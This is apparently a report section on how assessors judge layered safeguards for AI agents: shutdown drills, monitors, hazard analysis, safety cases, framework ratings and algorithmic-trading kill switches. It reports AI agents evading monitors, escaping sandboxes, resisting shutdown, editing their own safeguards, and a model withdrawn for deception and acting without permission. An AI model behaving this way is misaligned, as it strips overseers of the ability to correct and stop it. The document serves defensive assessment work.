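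But each blocked attempt is also a warning. If the operator had even a 10 percent chance of noticing each one and suspending the agent, the chance of 27 blocked attempts passing without a suspension would be only about 6 percent. Layers therefore protect much better when someone acts on blocked attempts. OpenAI's responders did not do so on June 27.

If an agent is trying to keep running, it has a reason to mislead its monitor, escape its sandbox and interfere with the shutdown command in the same emergency. Its goal is then a common cause of failure across these safeguards, and failure rates measured on well-behaved agents will be much too low. A reasoning-only monitor had a detection rate of under 11 percent against an evasive GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the shutdown chain at the start of this section would work less than 10 percent of the time, down from 71 percent.

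The formulas for common causes also rely on stable failure rates, so they do not solve this problem. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in one of their methods, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions and not working against the controls. They think attempts to quantify the risk of losing control of an AI system currently fail at every stage. There is no agreed way to divide the problem into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how a model is inclined to behave. They also decline to rank the hazards they found, because estimates made from public information would give a false impression of precision.

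The arithmetic is still useful for comparing designs. A company can see, without exact probabilities, that containment would make the invoice agent safer than a better switch would, or that a second monitor adds less protection if it alerts the same officer. The company should be much more reluctant to state that its safeguards fail together 2.9 percent of the time.

### The argument over layering

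The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AI safety researchers have adopted the comparison. Help Net Security's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, includes a Swiss cheese diagram. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. It concluded that safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages give stronger protection together.

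Supporters of layering generally argue that the alternatives are weak. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that no single technique makes AI safe enough, and compares AI to nuclear power, where plants need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose four layers for large networks of agents: the rules of the market in which the agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect this to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, which is a big assumption.

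Correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second safeguard, but even strong correlation can't make it harmful, because two safeguards can never fail together more often than the better one fails alone. This holds only if adding the second safeguard doesn't weaken the first, and most objections to layering safeguards are reasons to think it might.

One objection is that adding a safeguard can make people less careful. Suppose that a clerk who checks changes to supplier records misses 10 percent of the fraudulent ones. The company adds a monitor that misses 40 percent. The clerk now assumes that the monitor will catch most problems, becomes less careful and misses 30 percent. Together they miss 12 percent, which is more than the clerk missed alone. The fuel-storage guide raises a similar concern about tank operators who come to depend on software that was only meant to assist them.

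This is a good reason to measure the clerk's performance while the monitor is running. In the example, the monitor is worth having as long as the clerk's miss rate stays below 25 percent. The guide also recommends an attitude of "a chronic sense of unease", in which an organisation does not treat ten years without an accident as a sign that the next year will be safe.

Layers also add complexity. Each one brings software to maintain, credentials to protect and new ways for the parts to interfere with one another. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such interactions can cause an accident even when no single part has failed. For example, cancelling the agent's key could also stop staff from correcting the bank's list of approved accounts. False alarms also add up. If five safeguards each independently block 1 percent of legitimate payments, nearly 5 percent of them will be blocked, and the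 company's staff will start asking for exceptions. Simple safeguards avoid much of this. A daily limit enforced by the bank has few parts and needs no judgement, so it is usually a better second layer than another AI model.

The strongest objection to layered safeguards for AI at present seems to be that they let people neglect the weak ones. A design with six safeguards looks better than one with two, even if nobody has tested four of the six, and the people responsible for each can assume that another will catch whatever theirs misses. Carlucci and colleagues examined what developers have published about their safety arrangements and found several controls with nobody named as responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date. They also found a named authority for expanding a model's use but none for cutting it back. The companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so,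 but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

The process industries give no credit to a safeguard that fails the conditions for a protection layer. Under this rule, a company with two tested layers could claim more protection than one with six untested safeguards, and companies would have less reason to add safeguards for show.

Even allowing for the objections, it is unrealistic to rely on a shutdown control alone. To limit losses to about 3 percent of attacks without containment, the company would need detection, decision and stopping to each succeed about 99 percent of the time. Among the results Anthropic published for its more thorough monitor, only the one for artificial transcripts was that high. With the approved list in place, the company gets the same protection from a shutdown that fails 29 percent of the time, if the list and the shutdown fail independently. If their failures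 are as correlated as possible, the company still loses money in only 10 percent of attacks.

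## How assessors judge a layered design

Suppose the company with the invoice agent tells an assessor that its shutdown control and the bank's list of approved accounts together stop 97 percent of attacks. The assessor shouldn't accept the figure as it stands, because it is based on the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. The assessor can check whether the company has looked for ways both could fail (hazard analysis), whether its tests support its claim (a safety case), and what it has publicly committed to (a framework rating).

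### Turning hazards into tests

Carlucci and colleagues applied a hazard analysis method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to their generic AI developer. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work. The analyst starts with the losses the company wants to avoid and works back to the hazardous states that could lead to them. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, a condition the system must always meet.

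One of the eight hazards they identified is a deployment that nobody can safely roll back or shut down because too much depends on it. The matching constraint is that a deployment "must not create technical or operational dependencies" that would block a rollback or shutdown. Suppose that a year after the invoice agent starts work, the last clerk who could pay invoices by hand leaves. The stop button still works, but pressing it would mean no supplier gets paid, so staff will hesitate. An assessor can test for this by switching the agent off for a working day and checking whether the company still pays its urgent invoices before the bank's cut-off.

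Developers must also keep their evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independent of the system they are evaluating. In the researchers' scenario, coding agents can read and try to change the code of their own safeguards. To test the invoice agent, the assessor would log in with the agent's credential and try to edit the monitor's rules, then look up who wrote them. The company fails if the edit succeeds or if the agent drafted any of the rules.

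One constraint requires the delay in detecting and intervening to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, so it needs rewording before anyone can test it. The testable version requires detection, decision and stopping together to take less time than the harm takes to occur. If they don't, the researchers would slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight can keep up.

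They also specify what should happen when a constraint fails. If the company finds it can no longer shut the agent down safely, it must restore that ability before the agent takes any more actions that affect safety. If losses have already occurred, it must stop the agent by another route, such as cutting off its network access, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

STPA then examines each command that people can give. A stop command can cause harm if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when nothing is wrong, or if it comes too early or too late. The researchers collected about 250 ways in which commands could go wrong and grouped them into roughly 30 types. An easy drill of the invoice agent could miss several of these:

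- The agent's program has moved to another machine, and the command goes to the old one.
- A system has stored the agent's old permission and keeps accepting it after the company cancels the key.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the agent has ended.
- The command interrupts an update to a supplier's record after the agent has deleted the old details and before it has saved the new ones.
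- An earlier false trip has made staff reluctant to stop the agent again.

STPA does not give probabilities, and two analysts working from the same documents may find different hazards. The researchers used a language model to generate candidate scenarios and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. A long list of hazards therefore does not prove that a design is safe, and is mainly useful for suggesting tests.

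Because safeguards can weaken gradually after such tests, Carlucci and colleagues want developers to keep reporting a few operating figures: how much activity the monitor covers, how long staff take to intervene after an alert, how much work each reviewer has, and how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are. If the same three clerks check 300 changes a week in March and 900 in September, they are probably checking each one less carefully. The researchers propose giving the full figures to a designated auditor and publishing only totals, because the details could help an attacker.

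### A safety case for one shutdown claim

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Hazardous industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

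A good safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states in advance what finding would defeat it. Suppose the company claims that every hosted copy of the invoice agent halts within 10 minutes of an alert that the agent has changed a supplier's account number without a clerk's request, and that no queued action runs afterwards. The company chose 10 minutes because an attack could empty its bank account in 20 and the alert may take 5 to arrive, which leaves 5 minutes to spare.

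| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows about every hosted copy | A tester's count from cloud bills and bank records matches the company's inventory | A working copy that is not on the inventory |
| Every unrequested change of account number raises an alert | Planted changes, at different hours and by every route open to the agent | A planted change that raises no alert |
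| A person or program gives the stop command within 6 minutes of the alert | Times from unannounced drills, including nights and weekends | A drill in which nobody answers or the person on duty lacks authority |
| The command takes effect within 3 minutes without the agent's cooperation | The bank's log of the last action by each copy | A later action, or a stop script that the agent can edit |
| Nothing restarts the agent | Fresh counts an hour later and the next morning | A replacement copy |
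| No queued action runs | A test payment that never arrives, and a similar test for each other kind of queued action | The payment arrives, or the tester finds a kind of queued action that nobody has tested |
| The evidence describes the present system | A record of all changes since the last drill | A new model, data centre or payment route that no drill has covered |

No number of drills can prove that a shutdown control stops every copy of an AI system, though one failure would disprove it. A year of monthly drills without a failure would support only the much weaker claim that at least 78 percent of stops succeed. A safety case should give that figure or explain what other evidence justifies a higher one.

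An assessor should read the definition of the trigger before the evidence. If the company defined the trigger as the moment the duty officer confirms an attack, it could easily meet the 10-minute limit, because the clock would start only after the slowest steps. Even with a sensible trigger, the claim does not cover attacks that raise no alert, copies that somebody else hosts, or harm within the first 10 minutes.

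The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of a command. This is evidence for only the fourth sub-claim, not the one about queued actions.

The earlier steps take much longer. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through misconfigured DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, such a model would stop about 46 minutes after reaching the internet, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of that time.

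In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The September incident is better evidence because the company had not studied it beforehand, but it is a single, self-reported incident. An assessor would also want to check that coverage stays complete, because monitoring takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

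### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

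According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article, the documents would have to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague would then look for flaws in the argument and separately assess the risk in a dissent report, and the training team would have to reply. The senior reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. If someone found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw, the company would immediately start its plan for pausing all affected training.

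The dissent report is a good idea because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Its value depends on how much time and access the dissenter gets, and on whether colleagues suffer for writing harsh reports.

Under the guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert by a deadline. This helps when the person on call is asleep, but not when staff respond and misjudge the alert, as on June 27. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend keeping agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. That would make it harder for an agent to falsify evidence that a later safety case relies on.

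The guidelines leave the hardest judgements to the developer, which decides how many dangerous actions a monitor may miss, how long an alert may wait and how much risk is acceptable. All three senior reviewers work for the developer. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not require a safety case for shutting down a model that customers already use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks that following them fully would greatly improve on present practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could set some of these limits for all three companies, although they would still be writing their own rules.

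OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at later stages too. A model must pass one before OpenAI's employees use it for practical work and another before the public does. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and access, which is the right way to assess a layered design. But OpenAI says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which suggests that it won't review all of them.

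OpenAI also runs a test that could produce evidence against its own claims. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. An assessor should ask how often they succeed and, if the rate has fallen, whether the containment improved or the models stopped trying.

There is some evidence that internal review can stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. An assessor has more reason to trust a review process that has already led a company to give up a release, although a company that has never cancelled one may simply have safe models.

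On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to check part of its work, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Apollo's part resembles a test of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims:

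- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not tried it in internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

None of these claims is about whether OpenAI can stop every copy of a model. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

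### Ratings of published frameworks

Most outsiders never see a developer's hazard analysis or safety cases, but they can read its safety framework, which is its public policy for identifying and limiting severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores, so others can check the judgements.

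Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved a good deal by adopting commitments that others had already made.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
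|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including audit | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer many examples to follow. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Safeguards against loss of control were also weak, with companies mostly describing research they intended to do rather than measures they would have ready.

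Stelling and colleagues wanted frameworks to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can find and use leaked passwords until outside testers have shown that the company can stop every copy within 10 minutes. Outsiders with the test results could then tell whether the company had kept its promise, which nobody could do if it had promised only to consider shutdown measures "as appropriate", a phrase the researchers found attached to important commitments.

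California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them. The researchers found that some revised frameworks had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

The ratings are based on what companies' documents say, so a company can get credit for shutdown drills it never holds and none for excellent drills it doesn't mention. The researchers mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Some of the documents have also changed since then. OpenAI (2026) published an additional governance framework in May, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February. The 2025 scores are therefore better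 evidence of typical weaknesses than of how the companies rank today.

### The rules for algorithmic trading

Financial firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union already have to combine an emergency stop with other safeguards. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires them to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

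| What the regulation requires | Article | Nearest equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before first use and before any substantial update | 5 | Drills before launch and after each change of model |
| Limits when an algorithm first goes live | 8 | A small daily allowance in the first weeks |
| A yearly self-assessment and validation | 9 | A yearly review of all the safeguards together |
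| Kill functionality | 12 | Cancelling the agent's key and its queued payments |
| Limits on the price, value and volume of orders | 15 | The bank's daily limit |
| Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds | 16 | The monitor on account changes |

The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why a stop needs the other safeguards. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that penalised it in 2013. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, a setting meant for the new software activated a disused function on the eighth. That function sent millions of orders while handling 212 from customers, because it did not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

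Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. A perfect kill function used after 40 minutes would have saved only about $50 million, or 11 percent of the total loss. It would have cancelled waiting orders but couldn't have reversed completed trades. A second person checking all eight servers would probably have prevented the loss. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped most of it, even if no one understood what was wrong.

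An American rule already required brokers with direct market access to have risk controls, but the SEC found that Knight had violated it. An assessor might have missed the violation by reading only the firm's policies, but might have caught it by asking what would happen if a server missed an update.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Trading orders have a standard form, and each exchange lists the orders still waiting, so a firm knows where to send a cancellation. An AI agent may leave unfinished actions in email accounts, schedulers and other companies' systems. Prices and volumes are numbers that software can check in five seconds, but an AI monitor often has to judge what an agent is trying to do. An ordinary trading algorithm also doesn't read its monitor's rules or look for a way around the kill function, as an AI agent might.

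The European regime has a weakness that AI rules need not copy. The firm's own risk staff prepare the yearly validation report, its internal auditors check it and its senior management approves it. All of them work for the firm, even if they are independent of its traders. A year is also a long time between reviews for an AI system whose developer may replace the model every few months, so the duty to test before each substantial update is a better precedent.

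### How much credit to give runtime controls

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that one group of runtime controls (controls that act while a system is running) "remain brittle" and do not yet provide meaningful assurance of safety. If that were true of all runtime controls, an assessor could give no credit to the invoice agent's monitor or shutdown control.

But the conclusion covers only methods that steer a model as it produces its answer, for example by altering its internal activity or changing how likely it is to choose certain words. A developer might use such a method to make the invoice agent less willing to follow instructions hidden in an invoice. Researchers have found that these methods miss some cases and have unintended side effects, which is a good reason not to count steering as a separate layer of protection. These findings have little bearing on a bank that rejects a cancelled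 key, because the rejection doesn't depend on what the model was about to do.

Ziosi and colleagues are also cautious about monitoring, for a different reason. They see it mainly as a way to detect and report problems, so it reduces risk only if its signals reliably lead to timely action. The signals can also become less accurate as models and their users change. An assessor should therefore give a monitor credit only on the basis of recent test results, and only if someone has the authority to act on its alerts.

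For filters that block particular inputs or outputs, as for monitors, assessors need to know how much harmful behaviour gets through and how much legitimate work is lost.

Limits that an outside system enforces deserve the most credit, provided someone has tested them. For example, a bank may set its daily limit too high, or a clerk may be able to raise it, but a tester can check for both problems in an afternoon.

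### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor with little time should start with the count of copies and the test of queued actions, because these checks can quickly prove a company wrong. The other checks take longer but are more likely to reveal safeguards that fail together.

| Ask to see | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The definition of the trigger, and an estimate of the time to harm | The clock starts only when a person confirms the danger |
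| The hazard analysis, including hazards the company has not resolved | It lists only failures of single parts |
| An inventory of copies and an outsider's count | Both come from the same records |
| Times for every shutdown drill, including the failures | The company gives only an average, or all drills took place in office hours |
| A test of each kind of queued action | The evidence ends when the agent's program does |
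| Monitor results for each kind of attack, with the false-alarm rate and the share of activity covered | There is one overall detection rate, or the results come from an earlier model |
| A map of the log-ins, networks, models and people that the safeguards share | One password, server or officer appears in every layer |
| The names of those who can order a stop, with the night and weekend rota | Only one person can do it, or staff need approval from someone who may be asleep |
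| Proof that essential work can continue without the system | Nobody has tried it since launch |
| A list of exceptions to the rules, with their age and owner | Temporary exceptions are more than a few months old |
| A record of changes since the last full test | The model or its permissions have changed and the tests have not |
| The safety case, any dissenting report and the reply | No finding would have defeated the claim |
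| The assessor's own contract, and a list of anything the company refused to show | The company can suppress an unfavourable finding |
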